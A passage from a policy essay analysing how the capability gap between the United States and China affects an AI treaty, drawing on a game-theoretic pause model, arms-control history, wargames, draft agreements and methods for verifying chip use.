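If a decisive lead is 12 months, the window is 12 months at the start and 7.0 months after a year, and the pause is supportable to month 12.4. If a decisive lead is nine months, the pause is supportable only to month 5.7. A pause at parity can begin only if a decisive lead takes at least 6.89 months to build. Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, so the model can't show whether such a pause is feasible, but it shows that negotiators at parity would need to argue more about the size of a decisive lead than about benchmark scores.

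### Problems with the assumptions

The definition of a successful breakout is the weakest part of the model. Gan counts the leader as having lost its position when the follower overtakes its paused models. But in Gan's own simulation, when the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months before restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. That milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The follower loses its lead because, once ahead, it has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow.

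Gan acknowledges this and says the game applies where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, as a few months of superior hacking ability might be. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating, and inspectors need to worry about the leader instead. The pause would then be supportable to about month 22.8.

The time a follower has to respond to a cheating leader is the more important window for Beijing, but Gan analyses it less fully, setting it at 12 months throughout rather than deriving it. But a leader's hidden programme would benefit from new chips too. If the leader needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress for a decisive advantage, this window would shrink faster than the other one, and the last supportable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If the leader must reach the final milestone, the date would not change.

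Inspectors in the model never make mistakes, and both governments accept what they find. In practice, an inspector might mistake a civilian project for a breakout, and the other country might restart even though nobody had cheated. A one-in-five chance of a false alarm that started a race would reduce the gain from the pause from 1.5 to 1.2, and the pause would be supportable only to about month 12.

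The model also counts only the money and effort that inspections take, not the secrets they might expose. Coe and Vaynman consider that danger the main reason arms control is rare, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the trade-off between transparency and security among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. In month 0, each country is 0.64 better off in the pause than in a race, after subtracting the money and effort spent on monitoring. A country would not sign if inspections exposed secrets worth more than that to it. A loss of 0.3 would end the pause at about month 12, just as the false alarms would.

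Gan's model overstates the danger from the follower because it assumes a cheat can run its whole normal programme in secret, which would be hard once inspectors were counting chips. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute by the start of a deal. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, that would be between 1 and 14 per cent of its own. In the simple version of Gan's model, a programme of that size would need roughly 18 to 28 months to catch up, instead of 12. A reply in the same discussion argues that letting declared compute grow helps, because algorithms spread to secret projects and chips do not. This argument works for a cheat with hidden chips, but not for one that secretly trains in its declared data centres.

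### Which results survive changed inputs

In every variant Gan tries, the window shrinks if there is one to begin with. This follows from the growth of compute alone, whatever the payoffs. It holds even if AI progress is much slower than Gan expects. The main example assumes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. Doubling that to 36 months moves the last supportable date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. Both sides would see the shifts in power that Powell describes, but here the power to break out grows while the visible gap stays the same.

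The date depends heavily on the assumed risks. Those in the game are lower than the ones in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a full-speed American programme alone carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of that scenario, a race between the two countries carries an 80 per cent risk. A country that discovers a breakout would therefore rather wait than race, so its threat to restart is not believable at first. Safety research makes a race less dangerous as the pause goes on, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause is supportable only from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed programme carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the countries will pay for inspections for only about three days.

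The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens after one country reaches the final milestone. If its AI protects everyone from the other country's AI, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the other country carries on and faces the same dangers, the risk is 79 per cent.

Gan's finding that similar rivals have less time to respond is fairly robust, but it does not imply that a larger lead makes a treaty easier. The main example gives each country half of the control after a race, however far ahead the leader is. If the leader instead expects 55 per cent of the control, the follower has less to gain from the pause and more reason to cheat, and the last supportable date moves earlier, to month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it moves to month 2.9.

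Roussel and colleagues link the odds of winning to the size of the lead, and their formulas give a similar result. Suppose the winner takes everything and both countries are fairly sure what it would take to win. At parity, each will keep to a mutual pause if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it will pause however little it fears a catastrophe, but the follower will pause only if it considers one at least 3.9 times as bad. Their model has no inspectors and no response window, while Gan's does not let a larger lead improve the leader's odds. A wider lead gives the leader more time to answer a breakout but also gives the follower more reason to attempt one. Neither model shows which effect is stronger.

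## Past arms control and policy exercises

Rivals have accepted arms limits without being near parity. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the United States, and in 1963 the Soviet Union signed a limit on nuclear testing when it had about a seventh as many warheads as the United States. These cases contradict a common reading of arms control history, that rivals accept limits only near parity because a leader won't give up an advantage and a follower won't agree to stay behind. A treaty on AI therefore may not have to wait until Chinese developers have nearly caught up.

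| Negotiation | Balance of forces | What stayed outside the limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 9 American bombs, no Soviet ones | American bombs, until controls worked | No agreement |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | About 28,000 American warheads, 4,200 Soviet | Underground tests | Still in force |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five to three in battleships, United States to Japan | Number of cruisers | Expired in 1936 |
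| SALT I, 1972 | A little over 2,000 launchers each, but about 5,700 American warheads to 2,500 Soviet | Multiple warheads, bombers | Five-year freeze |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 64 Soviet interceptors, no working American ones, better American technology | Laboratory research | United States left in 2002 |

### A monopoly

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed handing nuclear technology to an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Once the authority could ensure that no other country could build a bomb, the United States would eliminate its own stockpile. The plan was based on an American report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which relied on openness and on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.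 Baruch also wanted automatic punishment for violations, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes as much tougher than anything in that report.

American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. They concluded that only an international agreement could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb.

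Moscow proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months and the details of inspection would come later. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required Soviet scientists to stop work while American bombs still existed, and even after disarmament only the Americans would have known how to build one. The Soviet plan would have required Washington to give up its bombs before it could check whether Stalin was making any.

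The Soviet Union abstained when the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the Baruch Plan on December 31, 1946. The Department of Energy's history page *International Control* attributes the abstention to Moscow's refusal to give up its veto and describes the plan as dead by early 1947. The United States had more than 100 atomic bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Stalin was too close to a bomb to accept such limits. Others blame Baruch, whose terms would have let a mostly pro-American body punish the Soviet Union without its consent. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so the first explanation is probably stronger. But an offer on those terms is a poor test of whether a country with a monopoly can ever reach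 a deal.

### A sevenfold lead

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had tried for five years to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections, which would have helped to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three.

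The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, which suited the United States, the leader in nuclear weapons. It had carried out dozens of them, while the Soviet Union had carried out two. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty would prolong American superiority by pushing Soviet testing underground, where tests were harder and more expensive and Americans had more experience. The Soviet Union led only in very large bombs. It had tested one of about 50 megatons in 1961, and the treaty stopped the United States from matching that test, but American officials saw little military use for such a weapon.

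It is less clear why the Soviet Union, the follower, signed. Some historians emphasise the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout. Marc Trachtenberg sees the treaty as part of a wider settlement over Germany, under which West Germany would remain non-nuclear. Soviet leaders also gave up little, since the treaty did not limit how many warheads they could build. The Soviet arsenal overtook the American one in the late 1970s, and the two countries carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

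China, which had not yet tested a nuclear bomb, called the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty a fraud and refused to join. For Beijing, a ban on atmospheric tests would have meant remaining without nuclear weapons. China exploded its first bomb, above ground, in October 1964.

### Five to three

The Washington Naval Treaty set unequal limits on its members' capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, many of them unfinished, if Britain scrapped 19 and Japan 17. The final treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, and it banned building new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

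Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size allowed. This mattered because Japanese planners believed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defending one. It would have been 1.43 times as strong if Japan had 70 per cent, but would be 1.67 times as strong with Japan at 60. In return for accepting the lower figure, Japan obtained a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, so an American fleet would have had to fight a long way from a secure base.

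Both sides found it easier to settle because of what they expected to happen without a treaty. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, and its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought it would lose an unrestricted building race to a much richer country. Sixty per cent of American tonnage was better than he expected without a treaty. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress did not want to pay for the ships, so Hughes was giving up ones that the country might never have finished.

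The Americans also knew the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept. According to the U.S. Army, a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley discovered it and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The NSA credits the bureau with helping the United States to out-negotiate Japan. Some historians think the codebreaking mattered less, because Hughes had decided on his plan before the conference and hardly changed it. On that view, the decrypts gave him the confidence to hold out for the 60 per cent he already intended to ask for.

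Fearon's theory predicts that private information can prevent a bargain. Here, one side didn't know that the other had learned its private information, and the main effect was on who got the better terms. There was little doubt about the size of the fleets. Munson, a US Navy officer, writes that American naval intelligence had prepared figures on other countries' warships, spending and building programmes.

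The battleship ratio held for 14 years, but competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1930 the same powers met in London to limit the number of cruisers too, and spent nearly two months on Japan's demand for a higher ratio. Many Japanese officers found the ratios humiliating. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. Historians still argue over whether the treaty postponed a Pacific war or fed the resentment that led to one.

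### Parity in one weapon

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) are the best evidence for the parity claim. When President Johnson pressed the Soviet Union in 1967 to limit missile defences, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin refused. Moscow agreed to talk a year later, when its missile numbers were rising quickly. It was adding more than 200 land-based missiles a year at the end of the 1960s, while the United States had stopped at 1,054.

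The talks produced two agreements in May 1972. SALT I froze missile launchers for five years at up to 2,358 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The freeze suited Washington, which had no plans to build more. It did not limit bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, or the number of warheads on each missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set equal limits of two defensive sites and 200 interceptors, which the parties later halved. Moscow already had a small defence but feared that American technology would produce a better one.

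The United States had begun to deploy missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, in 1970. The Soviet Union had not yet flight-tested any. That year each side proposed a ban that would have protected its own position:

- The American version banned flight tests and deployment and required inspectors on site. It would have stopped the Soviet programme before its first test, when American engineers had done most of their testing.
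- The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed tests, so Soviet engineers could have caught up.

The United States and the Soviet Union each rejected the other's proposed limits on multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), so MIRVs remained unlimited. The American advantage lasted only until the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union put MIRVs on larger missiles that could carry more warheads than the American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder beforehand about a world with MIRVs.

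Historians disagree mainly about what Washington intended in its talks with the Soviet Union. John Maurer argues that Nixon's officials used the talks to compete, by limiting numbers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, but not technology, where the United States was ahead. James Cameron gives more weight to Congress, whose growing opposition to new missile programmes left Nixon little choice but to accept parity. The launcher totals did not reflect an American lead of more than two to one in warheads, so the two sides were unequal even in this agreement.

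The unequal launcher totals were unpopular in the United States. In September 1972 Congress asked that no future treaty set lower limits for the country than for the Soviet Union, and the next major agreement set equal limits.

### When leaders and followers sign

In each agreement, the leader excluded at least one field where it was ahead. In an AI treaty, the United States might similarly offer to limit public releases but not the use of unreleased models inside a laboratory. China might ask for a ceiling on data centres that would let it reach the American level.

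Followers signed when the terms gave them more than they expected to get without a treaty, or let them keep growing. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 did both. It allowed Germany 35 per cent of Britain's naval tonnage, which was several times what Germany had and far more than the Treaty of Versailles allowed. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, before Germany had built up to the limit. A follower that accepts a low ratio is therefore not necessarily restraining itself.

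A freeze at current levels is harder for the country that is behind to accept. A ban on training any model stronger than today's best would resemble the American proposal on MIRVs if it stopped Chinese developers before they reached the American level. China would probably ask for time to catch up. Plan A partly addresses this by letting companies in several countries reach comparable capability.

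These cases disprove the claim that rivals sign treaties only when they are nearly equal, but they can't show whether parity makes agreement more likely. Historians know much more about treaties than about negotiations that collapsed early or never began. Suppose 20 pairs of rivals are unequal and four are nearly equal, and two pairs in each group reach an agreement. Parity would appear to make no difference in a list of treaties, which would include two from each group, even though the nearly equal pairs reached agreement at five times the rate.

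The record of arms control negotiations leaves out some important cases. In 1952, Vannevar Bush and other advisers wanted the Truman administration to consider an agreement with Moscow not to test hydrogen bombs, before either country had done so. Officials rejected the idea, and the first American test went ahead that November. Because Washington never made the offer, the episode appears in no list of failed negotiations. Cases of parity without a treaty are also easy to overlook. India and Pakistan have had nuclear arsenals of similar size for years, but no agreement limits them.

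### Where the comparison with AI fails

At the Washington conference in 1921, governments negotiated over navies they owned, so Hughes could offer to scrap American ships. Companies own the AI models and most of the chips, and each government would have to compel or compensate them. Companies also hold much of the information about the balance of AI capabilities, and neither government can count the unreleased models in the other country's laboratories the way naval intelligence could count ships in 1921.

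Software is also easy to copy. Scrapping a battleship removed it for good, but anyone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 can keep it whatever Beijing signs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how AI researchers use nuclear history, reports a related lesson that Toby Ord draws from the Manhattan Project. Ord expects that key ideas would leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety work just before powerful AI arrives. Limits on chips fit the naval precedent better than limits on models do, because chips are physical and hard to make.

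Speed may be the largest difference between AI and the weapons limited by past treaties. The SALT negotiations took two and a half years. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 35 points in that time, more than four times the typical gap between open and closed models in early 2026. A ratio based on this year's AI models would therefore be out of date before anyone ratified it. Negotiators could settle a battleship ratio because a battleship took several years to build and stayed in service for about 20.

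Limits on a technology are harder to accept when it has civilian uses. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests did not threaten commercial income, and finance ministers welcomed the savings from limits on battleships. A treaty restricting AI training would reduce the income of developers and their customers. The Baruch Plan faced a similar problem, since reactors could produce electricity as well as material for bombs. It proposed putting the dangerous plants under international management. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that researchers mostly draw warnings from the plan's failure, though some have revived the idea of an international authority.

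*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites precedents for its articles to show that governments can carry out such measures. Its case that the measures would work rests on separate arguments, many of them specific to AI.

### Exercises with players

Policy exercises avoid some of these problems because the players deal with AI directly. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI, four teams typically play technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. Drawing on 43 games over four years, its facilitators found that the teams usually fell into a race. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but often had trouble making them last. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, according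 to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

That last result fits Fearon's account of preventive war only loosely. The declining leader attacks there, whereas in the games the follower attacks because it expects the leader's advantage to become permanent. The games can't show how large a lead provokes an attack, because who is ahead depends partly on the teams' decisions. A team that plays aggressively may change both the gap and the chance of an agreement.

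RAND, an American research organisation, has a larger series of exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average one had about 13 players. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

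*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for government support. If the company is right and China meets its target, the American lead is a year or less.

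The players disagreed about what to do, depending on their beliefs about the technology. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's normal procedures.

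The six runs are useful evidence of how American officials might argue, but they show almost nothing about how the gap affects bargaining. All six used the same scenario, so the size of the lead did not vary. The players also represented only the American side, and no one played a Chinese government that could make or refuse offers. They acted as a committee of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy.

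Two games based on the AI Futures Project's scenarios allow a rough comparison of American and Chinese proposals for a pause. In one, the American government was alarmed about AI and proposed a pause, which the players secured easily. In the other, China was alarmed and proposed the pause, but the players failed to get it. The United States had far more computing power, and its leaders were not worried enough to stop. China had little to offer them and could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal.

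The result suggests that the leader's fear of AI matters more than the follower's, as it does in the two-period bargaining example. But it rests on one game of each kind. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time, and one participant thought China should have pushed harder and earlier for a deal.

None of these exercises isolates the effect of the gap. To do that, an organiser would have to run the same scenario many times with similar players on both sides, changing only the size of the lead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends a different exercise, in which players would work out what might lead Washington to block a Chinese AGI programme and how it could do so.

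## Draft agreements and the gap they assume

The most detailed proposals for a US–China agreement on AI assume that the United States will be ahead when it signs, but they differ on what would happen to its lead. Under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, the United States would give up most of it. Plan A would leave the two countries tied. Finke's paper on how an agreement should end assumes a seven-month lead and considers how a larger one would change the terms.

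| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Training compute, chips and AI research | Capabilities of new models | Training compute |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors | Each country's auditors, in the other's data centres | Left to other studies |
| American lead at the start | Six months (catch-up time) | "Significant" | Seven months (calendar lag) |
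| Duration | No end date | 2029 to 2040 | Five years, renewable |

MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. That is close to the calendar lag, so the estimate implies that China could maintain its pace without American progress to learn from. If China relies on diffusion as heavily as the follower in Gan's main example, catching up would take closer to a year.

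### What each proposal would do to the lead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot used about three times that limit to train Kimi K2, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than 300 times the limit. Developers in both countries would have to stop training frontier models, but American companies would lose more because they have more compute to give up. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The two governments would also form the treaty's Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed.

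MIRI acknowledges that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". But the treaty would protect the American advantage in chipmaking. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but any sale of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments. The treaty also restricts research into better chips and better ways to make them, which could stop SMIC from catching up with TSMC. China would gain access to Nvidia's chips but lose much of its chance to replace them with its own.

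The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029. Companies stop training new models while the governments negotiate the details, then resume in data centres that both countries monitor. The companies publish their algorithms, and the governments raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same pace for both countries. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, they pause to work on safety.

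Publishing algorithms would remove one of the leader's main advantages. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the plan, argues that China would agree because it shares American worries about AI and, since it is losing the race, would gain from "an enforced tie". *A short summary of AI 2040* infers that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead.

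The plan explains less well why the United States would agree. It assumes that the US government acts wisely, and it predicts that the leading American companies will oppose the deal. Yet in the bargaining examples above, a deal often depended on whether the side in the lead was frightened enough to stop.

Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries cap training compute, and asks when they should raise the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might dispute its findings. Finke expects a larger gap to make accuracy more important relative to precedent and ease of verification, provided the leader mainly wants to reduce the risks. This is probably because a leader that is far ahead can argue about safety for a long time without its rival overtaking it.

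Finke recommends a five-year agreement for a seven-month gap. A new organisation would spend those five years drawing up conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any party could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

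Four months' notice suits a seven-month gap better than a small one. If China began racing in secret on the day it gave notice, and progressed at the normal American pace, it would still be three months behind when the notice ran out. If it started only three months behind, it would catch up a month before the United States was free to resume. The draft treaty is much stricter about leaving, requiring 12 months' notice and making the departing country hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

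### Declaring and counting chips

Verification starts with finding the chips. The draft treaty gives each government 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The declaration lists locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and the government updates it every 90 days. Inspectors compare it with chipmakers' sales records, visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. Other inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site.

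*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, since a developer might spread one training run across several small sites. Tracking could begin now, because it needs access and staff more than new technology.

Undeclared chips are harder to find when fewer of them are in one place. MIRI thinks that 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide because they use so much power, and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

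Under the treaty's assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost a year to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a cluster of 1,000 would need nearly ten. The treaty restricts research as well as chips because better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two thirds a year. If that continued for two more years, the 1,000-chip cluster could match Grok 4 in about one year.

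Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they have no reliable sales records. Chinese companies might also refuse to declare them, since doing so would be evidence that American export controls had been breached. A treaty would therefore probably need to include an amnesty.

Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 28,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in four months if they all worked together. Repeating that training would not produce a frontier model in 2029, and a secret project would also have to do its own research. In a discussion under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a reply on the team's behalf gives such a project around a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected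 before 2040.

It is also harder to train a model on scattered chips than on chips in one building. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Frontier companies are still publishing better methods for decentralised training, so this difficulty may not protect an agreement for long.

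### Checking what the chips do

A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about five weeks. The treaty therefore calls for continuous on-site monitoring rather than occasional visits. Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish training from inference, which would remain legal.

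In one method, the operator records what every chip did and when, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check the records. The operator then has to show that the unexplained time is too short for a banned training run. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, and a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96 per cent of the data centre's chip-hours, or 99.6 per cent if it had 100,000 chips.

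Rerunning the work means copying a company's code and data, so it requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak them, and no such data centre exists yet.

Another method limits the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer text requests need to send out very little. Engineers could connect 128 chips with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside, which would make the group nearly useless for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this one of the most promising methods. The method requires physical access and only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors do not have to see any code.

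Less intrusive methods need more development. A secure processor attached to each chip could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, without showing either to an inspector. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Chips that securely report their own location may take two to five years. If nothing else worked, the two countries could switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the income from running existing models.

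Plan A's ceiling on capabilities is harder to verify than a limit on compute. Inspectors would have to test each model and confirm that it was the one the company used. Secure modes on Nvidia's chips may soon support a basic version of this check, but they might not withstand an attack by a government. Researchers also don't yet know how to test for many of the abilities that matter.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but that most of the verification methods it describes need years of work first. Until they are ready, governments would have to rely on closer physical inspection instead. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore expose more secrets than one signed after the technology was ready.

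### When China mainly inspects the United States

That study describes a scenario in which China threatens war and the resulting agreement is mostly one-directional, with inspectors chiefly monitoring the United States. The arrangement makes some practical sense, because a country with few chips has less to inspect. The United States would give up secrecy and some freedom to use its lead in exchange for avoiding a war, while China would give up little and might also receive economic benefits.

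The American share of the world's compute is already close to the scenario's 80 per cent. But the American lead in capabilities is much smaller than in the scenario, and China could plausibly catch up with a hidden project, so Washington would have little reason to accept one-way inspections today.

A large lead could also result in no treaty. According to the study, if export controls and strong security kept the American lead safe, Washington could control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least for a time. China's chances of getting a one-directional agreement would then depend on whether Washington believed China's threat.

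### Caps, ratios, freezes and payments

Negotiators could choose from several kinds of bargain, each of which affects the lead differently.

| Bargain | Who loses relative position | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal caps on training | The leader, which can no longer use its extra compute for training | It keeps its chips for serving customers |
| A fixed ratio of chips | The follower, if it expected to catch up | A better ratio than it has now |
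| A freeze at each country's own level | The follower | Use of the leader's models |
| A freeze at the leader's level | The leader | Limits on the follower's chips |
| Staged limits | The country whose position worsens during the early stages | Fixed dates for the later stages |
| Restraint in return for chips | The leader, if it supplies the chips | Inspection of how the follower uses them |

Equal caps are easiest to accept at parity, when neither side gives up more than the other. A country with a secure lead would have to give up a great deal. Caps may appeal more to a country whose lead is shrinking, because they prevent the follower from overtaking it.

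The United States could trade part of its lead for an agreement that fixes the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If compute accounts for half of progress and keeps growing at the recent pace, moving from the present seven to one to three to one would shorten China's lag from about seven months to four, and the old naval ratio of five to three would shorten it to two. If the American lead looked secure, China might accept three to one as an improvement. If China expected to close the gap without an agreement, it would want its share to rise over time or the ratio to expire. At parity, each side would probably insist on one to one.

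A freeze that holds each country at its own level keeps the follower behind, while a freeze at the leader's level lets the follower catch up. If the lead is shrinking, the leader therefore wants the first kind of freeze early, and the follower has reason to delay. If the two countries are at parity, the two kinds of freeze are the same.

MIRI suggests reaching its proposed treaty in stages. The governments would begin with a joint declaration and voluntary disclosures, then add secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. They would test inspection methods before accepting any limits. Neither side would have to give up much at first, but both would remain free to advance. The leader would lose some bargaining power with each year of preparation if the gap is shrinking, while the delay would hurt China if AI is speeding up American research.

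Washington could also reward China for restraint, for example by licensing large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. Beijing could rely on this reward because Washington couldn't take it back, but Washington would then worry that China might keep the chips and leave the agreement. Access to American models creates the opposite problem, because Beijing would worry that Washington could cut it off at any time.

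Plan A tries to solve this by putting new data centres in third countries. China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where each would be vulnerable to the other side. If the deal broke down, each government would be expected to destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. Both could therefore use the chips during the agreement without being able to count on having them afterwards. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make compute visible but has no real procedures for making decisions. This omission is serious if a dispute could end with both countries destroying their data centres.

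### Is the chance to restrain AI closing?

Waiting could make any of these bargains harder to enforce. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can therefore prevent the training of a dangerous model by monitoring large data centres, but once the model exists they have to monitor small ones too. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model, because the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte and training normally creates many copies.

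Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the compute needed. If they kept cutting it by two thirds a year, it would fall 27-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, when Plan A's agreement would be starting. A hidden cluster of 370 chips could then do what takes 10,000 now. Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by up to 60-fold a year. He considers algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections could still change its mind.

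Barnett acknowledges that nobody can identify the point of no return, so his argument supports cheap preparation better than it supports any particular signing date. He recommends tracking chips, developing monitoring technology and keeping chipmaking in a few countries. He would also encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them. The American rule of November 2026 may work against renting, because Chinese companies that can't rent large numbers of chips have more reason to smuggle them.

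Keeping chipmaking concentrated would also preserve the American lead. Washington could describe export controls on equipment as preparation for a treaty, but Beijing would have good reason to see them as an attempt to keep China behind.

Acting early is also politically difficult. MIRI judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop AI development. More capable AI might alarm them, but it would also make an agreement harder to verify.

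### Would limits favour the leader or the cheater?

Critics of Plan A disagree about which country would lose. Mowshowitz cites two commentators: Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality but not a deal that preserves American superiority, and Prakash, who adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no agreement is possible. Mowshowitz replies that many deals looked impossible until governments had a strong enough reason to make them.

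Yishan's objection applies most directly to a fixed ratio or a freeze at each country's own level. It is weaker against the draft treaty's training limits and Plan A's ceiling, which are the same for both countries. American opposition looks like the larger obstacle to these two proposals, because the United States would give up a lead it expects to keep or extend.

The objection that limits favour a cheater is strongest where inspectors can't find small clusters or a developer can train across many sites. But Plan A's team seems more worried about an open breakdown than a secret project. The reply in Mowshowitz's discussion gives about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken, five times its estimate for a successful covert project. Friedman explains in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can show whether a country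 has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

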